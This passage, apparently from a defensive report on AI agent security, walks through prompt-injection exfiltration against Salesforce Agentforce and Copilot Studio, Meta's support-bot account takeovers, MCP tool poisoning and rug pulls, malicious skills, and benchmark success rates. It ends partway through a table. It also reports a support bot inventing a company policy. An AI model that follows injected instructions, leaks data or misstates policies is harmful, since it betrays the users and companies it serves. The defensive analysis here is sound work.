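SalesBleed could also leak data through Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. When a link appears in a Slack message, Slack fetches the page to build a preview. If an agent posts a link with data in its address, the preview request delivers the data to the attacker before anyone clicks. The browser rules on Salesforce's own web page cannot stop this request because Slack makes it.

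The last flaw let the attacker send messages rather than collect data. Agentforce could reply in Slack discussions without asking the user to confirm and without clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider who filled in a web form could therefore make the company's own agent post a phishing message inside the company. Such messages try to trick readers into giving up passwords or other information.

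| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Web-to-Lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| Data taken in the demonstration | Leads' email addresses | Company names, deal sizes and email addresses |
| Exit | Image address on an expired but approved domain | DNS lookup or image request that passed the URL check, and Slack previews |
| Repair | Corrected domain list, then Trusted URLs | Corrected URL check, then sender labels and confirmation in Slack |
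| Time from report to repair of the URL weakness | About 6 weeks | About 11 weeks |

The Slack flaws took longer to repair than the URL check. Poireault dates the URL repair to 18 August 2026 and treats it as the end of the problem. According to the Japanese-language report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), the researchers confirmed the URL repair on 19 August and the labels that identify who posted a message on 20 August. They confirmed the full set of fixes, including mandatory confirmation before an agent posts, on 21 September, 16 weeks after the flaws were first reported.

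A planted lead also stayed in the database after an attack, and its instructions could take effect each time someone asked about it. A company that installs a patch should also search its old records, because a lead planted earlier may still be there when someone finds another way to get data out.

The amount of data at risk depended on what the agent could search. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but according to its report, the injection could have been used to extract anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. The agent was working on a lead and did not need to open unrelated accounts. Narrower access would have reduced the theft even with the URL check broken.

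### Demonstrations and actual losses

Capsule Security's findings fall between the two Salesforce attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in an international AI incident monitor, reports that Capsule found injection flaws in both Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. In each case, an attacker could use a public form to extract company data, and both vendors issued patches. Earlier, in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Zenity's Sharbat (2025) described full data exfiltration after a Copilot Studio agent was hijacked.

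The monitor's statement that the flaws "were exploited in practice" comes from an automated classification and does not show that a criminal used them or that a company lost data. Reports on AI security often fail to distinguish attacks that worked on a real product from attacks carried out against a real victim, partly because "real-world exploit" can mean either. EchoLeak was a real-world exploit only in the first sense. For SalesBleed, 三村 found no confirmed misuse in public documents.

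A successful demonstration proves that a route existed in software customers were using, and that the combined safeguards failed to block it in the configuration the researchers tested. It can also show how little the attacker needed, which was an email address for EchoLeak and a public form for the Salesforce attacks. Aim, Noma, Zenity and Capsule have a reason to stress the danger because they all have products to sell. But Microsoft and Salesforce spent weeks on repairs, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real.

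Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does. Researchers publish the version of an attack that worked, usually without saying how many earlier versions failed. Their test systems may also differ from the ones companies use. 三村 notes that the agent in Zenity's research environment had access to accounts as well as leads, and a company that had restricted its agent to leads would have lost less data.

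The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that these attacks haven't happened, because they leave few traces that a victim would notice. The agent uses permissions it already has, the employee gets a normal answer, and the only oddity may be a missing picture. An investigator would need old records of DNS lookups and web requests, which many companies delete after a short time.

There is better evidence that the flaw keeps coming back. Willison's 2025 article lists 14 earlier cases, dated between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and xAI. He says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. By September 2026, Willison had tagged 30 blog posts "lethal-trifecta", though some are commentary, so the figure is not a count of incidents. In Agentforce alone, three security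 companies reported data leaks in little more than a year.

### The ways out

Vendors concentrate on exits because an exit is easier to close than the injection itself. For a company checking its own agent, the main exits are these:

| Exit | How the data leaves | What the victim has to do | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | In the link's address | Click | Removing links to unapproved domains |
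| Image in a reply | In the image's address | Open the reply | Removing the address, backed by a content security policy |
| Link preview | In a request from a messaging service | Nothing after the message appears | Switching off previews for agents' messages |
| DNS lookup | In the name of a server | Open the reply | Removing the address before the browser sees it, and filtering lookups on the network |
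| Permitted domain | Through an approved site that relays requests or has changed owner | Open the reply | Keeping the approved list short and checking it regularly |
| The agent's own tools | In an email, a changed record or a published file | Often only ask a routine question | Limits on the tool itself, or human approval |

One attack can use several of these exits. EchoLeak combined an image with a permitted domain, and its earlier version used a link. A permitted domain is the easiest exit to overlook, because the approved list looks like a defence. The list is safe only if no attacker ever controls a page on an approved domain and no service there forwards requests elsewhere. PromptArmor advises against using broad patterns to approve every site on a platform where outsiders can publish. It also recommends blocking images from approved domains unless the agent has a reason to show them.

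Data masking can limit what a hijacked assistant leaks. PromptArmor describes a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model, so a hijacked model can't send the real values out in a web address. The setting can recognise names, email addresses, phone numbers and company names by their pattern, but not deal sizes. To hide those, a company would have to mark the field as sensitive.

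None of these measures controls the agent's own tools. An agent that can send email can leak a file by attaching it, without using a hidden image. PromptArmor notes that URL redaction in Agentforce has no effect on tool calls, so the company needs other controls for them, such as human approval. Designs that track where data came from and restrict where it may go are a more general solution, but they also have drawbacks.

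A hijacked agent can also set up a later leak without sending any data during the attack. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Bargury against Salesforce Einstein. He planted customer cases that looked harmless. When a sales representative asked about the latest cases, the agent rerouted customer contacts through attacker-controlled domains. A filter that searched the agent's reply for stolen data would have found none, because people had not yet written the emails that would be exposed.

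The online shop faces the same problem with the four tools of its support agent. Restricting the email tool so that it sends order details only to the address on the customer's account would not be enough to prevent exfiltration, because the agent can also change that address. An injection could make the agent replace the address with the attacker's and then send the order history there. The shop has to consider the two tools together and require proof from the customer, through a channel the agent does not control, before any address changes.

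## Customer-facing agents and the authority they carry

The shop's support agent can open every customer's orders and change any customer's email address, but the person typing to it is entitled to access one account at most. The shop has to verify that person's identity before the agent uses its access. Several companies failed to do this properly in 2025 and 2026, and in some cases attackers succeeded just by asking the agent for what they wanted.

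### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

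A support agent acts on customers' requests using permissions the shop gave it. If a customer asks for someone else's order history and the model requests it, the database returns the records because the agent has full access. Whether this happens depends largely on whose identity the agent uses when it calls a tool.

A customer-facing agent can act with the user's own rights. When a logged-in customer chats with the agent, the software attaches her login to each tool call, and the database blocks access to anything she could not open on the website herself. Alternatively, the agent can use a service account, which belongs to the software and needs rights covering every customer the agent might serve. Developers like service accounts because they only have to configure one login, which also works for background agents and for customers who are not logged in. But the database then receives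 every request under the same login, so it cannot limit each customer to her own data. Anyone who steals the account's access token can also use all of its rights without going through the agent.

*Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Beede at the 2026 hacker conference DEF CON 34, reports on a month of attacks against two agents that employees used through Slack. The agents acted through service accounts that had more rights than the employee making the request. There were also problems when they acted on behalf of individual users. In threads with several participants, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data, and access to GitHub continued after an account was explicitly disconnected. Using a person's own rights is therefore safe only if the software keeps track of whose request it is handling and gives up access when that person withdraws it.

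### Where the identity check belongs

Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an email address. The model asks for a name and an order number, judges whether the answers are good enough and calls the tool, which carries out any call it receives. An impostor could read the order number off a parcel label, or get the model to accept a false claim that an employee had already checked his identity. The model could also fail to ask.

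The shop can put the check in the tool instead:

1. The customer logs in, and the shop's server records which account the session belongs to.
2. She asks the agent to change her address. The model produces a tool call that contains the new address and has no field for an account number.
3. The shop's software adds the account number from the session, which the model cannot alter.
4. The tool sends a code to the address already on the account.
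5. The customer types the code into a form outside the chat. The tool compares it with the one it sent and only then makes the change.

An impostor without the customer's login now cannot reach her account, whatever he tells the agent. If he has stolen her login but cannot open her mailbox, he can use this tool only to send her a code she did not request, which also warns her. The order tool likewise needs to return orders only for the account in the session. The refund tool should also check that the order belongs to that account and that the amount does not exceed the price.

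Under this design, a customer who has lost both her password and access to her old mailbox can neither log in nor receive the code, so the shop has to accept weaker evidence or hand the case to an employee. Most account recovery cases are like this, and Meta gave that work to an AI assistant.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised to make account recovery "faster and simpler" for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026, the company said it was extending AI support to all accounts on both services. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers, notes that the assistant could reset passwords and perform other critical account maintenance. Meta advertised this ability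 as "Solutions, not just suggestions."

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method shown in a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the target's home town. He requested a password reset, then asked the assistant in a chat to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him reset the password.

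The code proved only that the attacker had access to his own email. Meta explained in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, that its system had failed to check whether the address matched the one on the account. The system should have rejected the request but instead sent the attacker a reset link. Meta attributed this to a bug in "a separate code path" and maintained that the support tool itself had "functioned as intended".

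The attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora was apparently another victim. Other attackers went after short usernames, which collectors buy. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, two of these were reportedly worth over $1 million combined. Victims told 404 Media that they could not reach a human about their problem.

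Most of the victims were not famous. Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the fullest count, with 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. According to the filing, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, so the attacks continued for more than six weeks. Telegram users may have known of the method earlier, since reports put the first mentions in March.

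News outlets disagree on whether the national total of 20,225 affected Instagram accounts is a minimum or a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security) says "at least", while *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Meta calls it an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta called the state's count of 37 users an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. The national total is probably uncertain for the same reason. But the Nebraska count included only accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If the national count also excluded accounts with this protection, it would have missed any that attackers managed to enter.

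Reports disagree on whether the hackers got into accounts protected by two-factor authentication. Engadget and The Decoder reported that the method bypassed it. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for examining app code, says she lost a secondary account that had it switched on. Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only where it was off, and the hackers who released the video also said their method failed against protected accounts. Meta and the hackers had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is some evidence that the protection worked. Wong may have lost her account in another way.

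Meta first switched the tool off. It also cancelled the reset links the tool had generated, made affected users verify their identity and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to correct the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other services. By 12 June, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that the bug was fixed and that an intruder might also have entered connected Facebook or Threads accounts.

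The timing of the repair is less clear. Meta dated both the discovery and the shutdown to 31 May, but The Decoder describes an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May. Android Authority reported takeovers after Meta had declared the problem solved. It also reported claims on Telegram that the company had only removed a button and left the underlying system reachable. These accounts would be consistent if an early fix was incomplete, though Meta has not described an early fix.

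Meta also objected to the word "breach", saying that nobody had intruded into its systems, according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw that allowed MetaAI support bot to hand out password* quotes the company as saying, "There was no breach of our systems and people's Instagram accounts remain secure." That quotation may refer to a different event, because it concerns an outsider requesting password-reset emails, and TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit* mentions that Instagram had denied a breach in January after users received such emails.

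Meta was right in a narrow sense, because the attackers used a support channel that was open to everyone and did not break into a server. This made little difference to the account holders, because a stranger could have read their direct messages. Meta itself reported the incident to Maine under the state's data breach procedure.

### Prompt injection or missing authorisation?

The Decoder calls the Instagram case a prompt injection "at its core", because a language model cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious instruction. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and concludes that companies should not connect a support bot to a process that allows "one-shot account takeovers".

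Willison has the better argument. A definition of prompt injection broad enough to cover any text that a model follows from an attacker without authority would also cover every lie a customer tells a chatbot. Linking a new email address was part of the assistant's job, and the request in the hackers' video didn't tell the model to ignore its rules or claim to come from Meta. A filter that looked for attacks would probably have missed it, because it was worded as a polite request to update an address.

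A plain web form connected to the same recovery code would also have sent the link to the stranger if that code failed to compare the two addresses. If the code had compared them, even a completely manipulated assistant could not have sent the link. The missing check was therefore the main cause. The assistant may have made the attack easier to find and repeat, and it removed the employee who might have become suspicious, although employees also fall for such tricks, as Ian Goldin of the security group Black Lotus Labs told Krebs on Security.

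Some doubt remains because Meta has not explained which steps the assistant handled and which the recovery code handled. If the only safeguard was an instruction telling the model to compare the addresses, the model's susceptibility to deception would matter more. The Decoder also relays an unconfirmed report of another method that would be much closer to prompt injection, in which attackers got the assistant to enter a supposed development mode and gave it fake evidence that someone had hacked the account.

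### What support systems accept as proof

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, looked for similar mistakes in other companies' support agents and presented his results at DEF CON 34. Within a few weekends, his reports earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the techniques but does not report how many agents withstood them. The techniques that concern identity all exploit something the support system wrongly accepted as proof.

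| What the system accepted | Why it was not proof |
|---|---|
| The sender's address on an email | Anyone can forge it, and the attacker could copy himself in on the reply |
| An email that passed the mail server's authentication | The message named two senders, and the server checked one while the agent opened the other's account |
| A genuine email from the customer's mailbox | It was an automatic out-of-office reply that repeated a subject line written by the attacker |
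| A one-time code with a limit on guesses | Another spelling of the same email address gave the attacker three more guesses |
| The last four digits of a US Social Security number, on a telephone line | The attacker could try one combination after another |
| An email address from a customer who had verified it | The mail system and the customer database read the same unusual address differently, so the agent returned another customer's profile |
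| An earlier approval quoted in the email | The attacker had typed the quotation himself, and the agent treated it as permission for a $4,200 refund |

Email authentication does not stop the out-of-office reply attack, because it verifies only where a message came from. The reply comes from the customer's mail server with a valid signature, but the customer never wrote the instruction in it. Requiring the customer to type a code into a separate form would stop this attack, because an automatic reply cannot fill in the form.

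An agent that reads a support inbox can also gain authority outside the company's own systems. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out that the inbox may receive password-reset codes for the company's accounts with other services, such as social networks. An attacker who gets the agent to pass on such a code can take over the account. The company can avoid this by having the codes sent to a mailbox that the agent does not read.

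### An inbox that anyone could use

Zenity's Copilot Studio attack exploited a more basic assumption, that anyone who wrote to a support address was a customer with an ordinary question. Microsoft had published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. Whenever an email arrived, the agent looked up missing customer details and forwarded the request to the right employee. Sharbat and his colleagues at Zenity built and attacked a simplified replica, so the case does not show that anyone took data from McKinsey.

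The researchers carried out every stage of the attack without any employee taking part. They first got the agent to email them the names of its tools and data files, then used those names to write an email that made it send them a whole file of account managers. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another email made the agent retrieve customer records from a connected Salesforce system and send as many as would fit in one message.

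Unlike the Instagram case, this attack used prompt injection, but it succeeded only because the agent could look up customers unrelated to the email and the model could choose who received the answer. A tool that returned only the sender's own records and replied only to the address on file would have given the researchers nothing of value. Even if an attacker had forged a customer's address, the tool would have sent that customer's data only to the customer.

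Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. It fixed the flaw on 24 April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it. The researchers concluded from their own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked their wording, and Sharbat warns that other wordings would still work. He advises companies to specify which email addresses may start an agent. That suits an internal agent, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. According to the researchers' website, mbgsec, they found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet, though not all of these necessarily had access to customer records.

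### Ordinary flaws around the agent

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its chatbot can receive messages through outside services such as Slack, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider could use this connection to impersonate any user. He named the flaw BodySnatcher, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-12420.

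The connections for AI agents used a secret to verify that messages came from an approved service, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it against any of them. The software then matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. An attacker who knew the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

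In Costello's view, these mistakes alone did only limited harm. The attacker could send a deceptive message to a human support worker under someone else's name but could not receive the answer. The AI agents made the flaw critical, because Costello found an internal route by which the chatbot could start any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to run. ServiceNow had supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any database table, including those listing users and their roles. In his demonstration, the agent created a new user, made that user an administrator and enabled the attacker to log in.

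The software treated the order as an administrator's, so the agent did not have to be deceived by clever text, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the example agent particularly well.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of its hosted systems a week later, gave patches to customers who host their own, and knew of no one exploiting the flaw. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. AppOmni, which sells protection for this kind of software, still advises companies to require a second proof of identity when linking accounts, approve agents before deployment, and remove unused ones.

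The McHire exposure of 2025 happened through a staff login page and did not involve the model. McHire is a recruitment website for McDonald's restaurants, where a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' details. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry first tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and logged in with "123456" as both username and password.

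From there, Carroll and Curry could change the applicant number in a request and receive another person's contact details and chat with Olivia. The server checked that they were logged in but not whether they had a right to that applicant's record. The applicant numbers ran to about 64 million. They opened only a handful of records, so that figure is a measure of how many were accessible, not how many were stolen. A company that tested only how Olivia responded to hostile prompts would have missed this flaw and concluded that the chatbot was quite secure.

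### Authority to speak for the company

A customer-facing agent can also commit the company through what it writes, even without tools. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer had linked to the correct page.

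Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, it found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement through its chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the statement and lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports damages of $650.88.

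Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re*). The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for what appeared there. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

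The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases. The case also involved an honest customer. Someone who manipulated a company's AI agent into promising a large refund would probably find it hard to claim that they had reasonably relied on the promise.

An agent's false statement can cost a company money even if nobody sues. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was an AI system that had made up the policy.

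Fortune reports that the story spread quickly among developers, with some users saying they were cancelling their subscriptions and others complaining about the lack of transparency. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, eventually acknowledged the mistake on Reddit. Sam's human name probably made matters worse, since customers had no reason to treat its email more cautiously than an employee's.

Permission checks on tools cannot prevent this kind of error, because every support agent must be able to write replies. The shop could reduce the risk by having its software insert the approved wording whenever a customer asks about refunds, prices or account rules. It could also send an employee any question that the approved text does not answer. Customers would then wait longer for some answers, and the shop would save less by using an agent.

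## Tools, connectors and their supply chain

The online shop wrote its agent's four tools itself, so it knows what they do and what they return. Most companies also connect their agents to tools that other people wrote, such as a courier's parcel tracking. The programs that provide such tools are often called connectors. A connector's supplier writes text that the agent reads, and may also be able to run code on the company's computers.

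### How an agent discovers and calls a tool

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet. The agent's software contains a client that talks to the server. The exchange below follows the official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), applied to a shop that connects a courier's server:

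1. The client asks the server for its tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name ("track_parcel"), a description in ordinary language ("Returns the delivery status of a parcel") and the parameters it accepts (a tracking number).
2. The shop's software puts the names and descriptions into the model's context.
3. A customer asks where her lamp is. The model produces a tool call with the tool's name and her tracking number, and the client sends it to the server.
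4. The server runs its own code and returns a result, such as "Delivered Tuesday, left with a neighbour". The client adds this to the context, and the model reads it before answering her.

The model has now read two pieces of text from the courier, the tool's description and the result of the call, and either can contain instructions. The description was in the context before the customer typed anything and would have been there even if the agent had never called the tool. The result arrived only after the call, but the courier can write a different one each time.

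In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the model's input as the system prompt joined to a list of tool names and descriptions, along with the user's request and the results so far. A malicious server appends its own tool names and descriptions to that list. The supplier's text therefore comes after the company's own rules, in the part of the context that models learn to obey first.

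The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and see what data it contains before the client sends it. When an agent runs in the background, nobody is there to review the call. The specification also requires servers to sanitise their output, but whoever runs a hostile server will ignore that rule.

### Poisoned descriptions

Invariant Labs, an AI agent security company, demonstrated "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its researchers built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read a private key on the user's computer and pass it to the tool in an extra parameter. The user got the right sum, and the agent's interface showed only a shortened version of the call, without the key.

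The code of such a tool can be harmless, because the agent's other tools do the damage. A reviewer who reads the code but not the description will miss the attack.

Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, tested how models respond to tool descriptions that are merely alarming. They added warnings to harmless tools for managing code repositories, for example that a tool was dangerous and might expose sensitive information. All four models tested used the tools anyway, but GPT-5 and Grok-4 made the new repositories private, so the supplier's wording changed their behaviour, in this case for the better.

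### Tools that imitate or override others

Under the MCP specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Clients should distinguish between them, for instance by adding a server identifier before the tool name. The server's self-declared name is not a reliable identifier, because another server can use the same name.

Zhang and colleagues tested imitation with a tool that looks up medical articles. They added a copy with the same description and "_v1" at the end of its name. If the agent chose the copy, it received a fake error message with instructions to read someone's phone number and write it to a file. Across ten models, attacks of this type succeeded in 14.62% of attempts. The rate was 30.38% when the copy's description instead called it the best tool in the world.

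A hostile tool can also interfere with a trusted one without replacing it, which researchers call shadowing. In an example from Zong and colleagues, the description of a tool called "security_validator" contains an instruction for the agent to read a configuration file before calling a stock-price tool from another server. The stock-price tool works normally, and its supplier sees an ordinary request. *MCP-DPT* (2026) classes this as a cross-origin violation, a term from web security. Browsers stop a script on one website from reading another site's pages, but an agent's context has no such barrier between descriptions from different servers.

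### Tools that change after approval

A supplier can change a tool after a company has checked and approved it. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, but the notice contains no details, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. According to *MCP-DPT*, agent software often starts every registered server each time the computer starts, without asking the user again.

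Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a server that offered a random fact of the day. After the user approved it, the server switched to a description with instructions for using a separate WhatsApp connector, a tactic researchers call a rug pull. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number.

The client can store a fingerprint of each approved definition and stop when the definition changes. This would catch this attack, but not a change to the code behind an unchanged description. If the connector runs on the company's own machines, the company can keep the version it has checked, but with a remote server the company depends on the supplier.

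### Malicious packages and skills

Many connectors are software packages that developers download from public registries. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that malicious code in such a package runs wherever someone installs the package. The attacker does not have to manipulate a model.

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service that was not involved in making the package. Its developer copied Postmark's own connector and published about fifteen harmless versions. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a single line of code added in a newer version secretly sent the developer a copy of every email. A shop that used the package for its support agent would have disclosed password resets and order details for as long as the package stayed installed, while customers received their messages as usual.

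A genuine publisher can also distribute malicious instructions. In July 2025, an outsider got a prompt with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources into the public source code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon then shipped the prompt in an official update of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon replaced that version and said no customer resources were affected.

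Agents can also load skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, has a public marketplace for skills. Koi Security examined 2,857 of them in February 2026 and classed 341 as malicious. Most of these included instructions for the user to install password-stealing software, presented as a prerequisite. A filter that looks for instructions in outside text is of little use against malicious skills, because any skill consists largely of instructions that the agent is meant to follow.

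### Flaws in the connector's own code

An honest supplier can still write an insecure connector. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examines MCP servers open to anyone on the internet and considers an attacker who has no account and only sends them web requests. Some servers insert a parameter into an operating system command without checking it, so the attacker can add a command of their own. Others fetch any web address they receive, which lets the attacker use them to request pages from the company's internal network, including a cloud provider's metadata service, which may hold login credentials.

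*MCP-in-SoS* (2026) found that weaknesses in open-source MCP servers often occur together. Poor access control lets an attacker reach a tool, and the tool's unsafe handling of input then lets them steal or change data.

Software on the user's side can have the same flaw. Many people used a program called mcp-remote to connect agents on their own computers to remote MCP servers. In July 2025, the security company JFrog disclosed that a malicious server could send mcp-remote a crafted web address during login, and the program would run commands hidden in that address on the user's computer. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw, listed as CVE-2025-6514, was fixed with an ordinary software update.

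The newest MCP specification, from July 2026, leaves another check to server developers. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls gives the agent a reference, such as a shopping basket number. The specification advises servers that identify their callers to check on every call whether the caller may use that reference. A server that skips this check has the same flaw as the McHire website, which did not check whether users were allowed to use the applicant numbers they submitted.

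### Harmless tools that return hostile content

A well-written tool with no malicious code can still bring an attack into the agent's context, because it fetches text that other people wrote. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with the GitHub server from Willison's example. When the owner of a public repository asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent followed instructions that the researchers had put in one of them and published details from private repositories. GitHub could not fix this by correcting the server's code, because the server had returned the issue exactly as written.

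A coding agent that queries a live service faces a more persistent attacker, because a malicious service can repeat its advice after each attempt and adapt it to what the agent has just done. In the main tests by Fu and colleagues, which used five models in a simple test framework, hostile error messages from such a service worked in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). They worked in 61.3% of trials against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. One attack kept agents in a loop of repairs and retries that used more than 2,000 times as much text as the normal task.

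### Two safe connectors that leak together

Suppose the shop connects its overnight support agent to an order database and to a courier's claims service. A reviewer approves the first connector because it can only read, and the second because it has no access to the shop's records.

| | Order database | Courier's claims service | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Yes | No | Yes |
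| Returns text that outsiders wrote | Yes, customers' delivery notes | No | Yes |
| Sends data outside the shop | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the lethal trifecta, and neither review could have found it. An attacker could use it like this:

1. He orders a cheap lamp and types instructions for the agent into the delivery note.
2. He emails the shop that the lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up his order, and the note enters the context.
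3. The model follows the note and looks up the names and addresses of other customers.
4. The agent files a damage claim and puts those records in the field that describes the damage.
5. The courier emails a copy of the claim to the person who received the parcel, as it does with every claim. That person is the attacker.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) calls the underlying mistake cross-tool forwarding, in which one tool's output goes into another with no limit on the content and no check on the destination. The shop could fix it by making the claims tool accept only an order number and a type of damage from a fixed list, so that the model would have no field for an address list. The shop's software would also check that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in.

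A company has to check each new connector against all the others. Four connectors make 6 pairs and ten make 45, and some attack routes need three or more tools.

The security company LayerX published a real case of this kind in February 2026. Claude Desktop Extensions are packaged MCP servers that users install in Anthropic's desktop application with a click and that run with the user's full rights on the computer. LayerX combined a Google Calendar connector with an extension that can run commands, and put instructions in a calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and take care of them, Claude downloaded and ran the attacker's code. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

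Anthropic declined to fix this, saying the attack was outside its threat model because users choose which local servers to install and what permissions to give them. This argument has some merit, because the extension that ran the commands did what its user had installed it to do, and blocking it would remove a feature that developers want. But the user approved each connector separately and did not agree to let the sender of a calendar invitation run commands. A person who installs a calendar connector has little reason to expect that an invitation can start a program. A company that allows these extensions on staff computers has to prevent such combinations itself.

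### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Attackers can also steal the credentials a connector uses to access another system. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored access tokens that let Drift read and write data in those companies' Salesforce accounts. Anyone who has such a token can use it to get in without a password or a second proof of identity.

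Salesloft's investigation found that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys that would let them into other systems. Google's threat-intelligence team estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The victims included the security vendors Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

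Nobody sent the chatbot a hostile prompt, and the thefts would have worked the same way if Drift had contained no language model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have protected any of these companies. The victims had little influence over how Salesloft protected the tokens, but they could decide how much data each token gave access to. Limiting the tokens to the records Drift needed would have reduced the loss, and so would a rule in Salesforce that accepted them only from Drift's own servers.

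### What the MCP benchmarks measured

MCP Security Bench tested how often attacks through tools succeed. Zhang and colleagues altered 304 working tools to make 405 hostile ones. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six attacker goals, such as changing a stored phone number, to make 2,000 test cases. The agents ran real tools, and the researchers inspected the files and programs afterwards to see whether each attack had succeeded. The average attack success rate across ten models was 40.35%, but it depended heavily on the attack method.

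| Where the attack is | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
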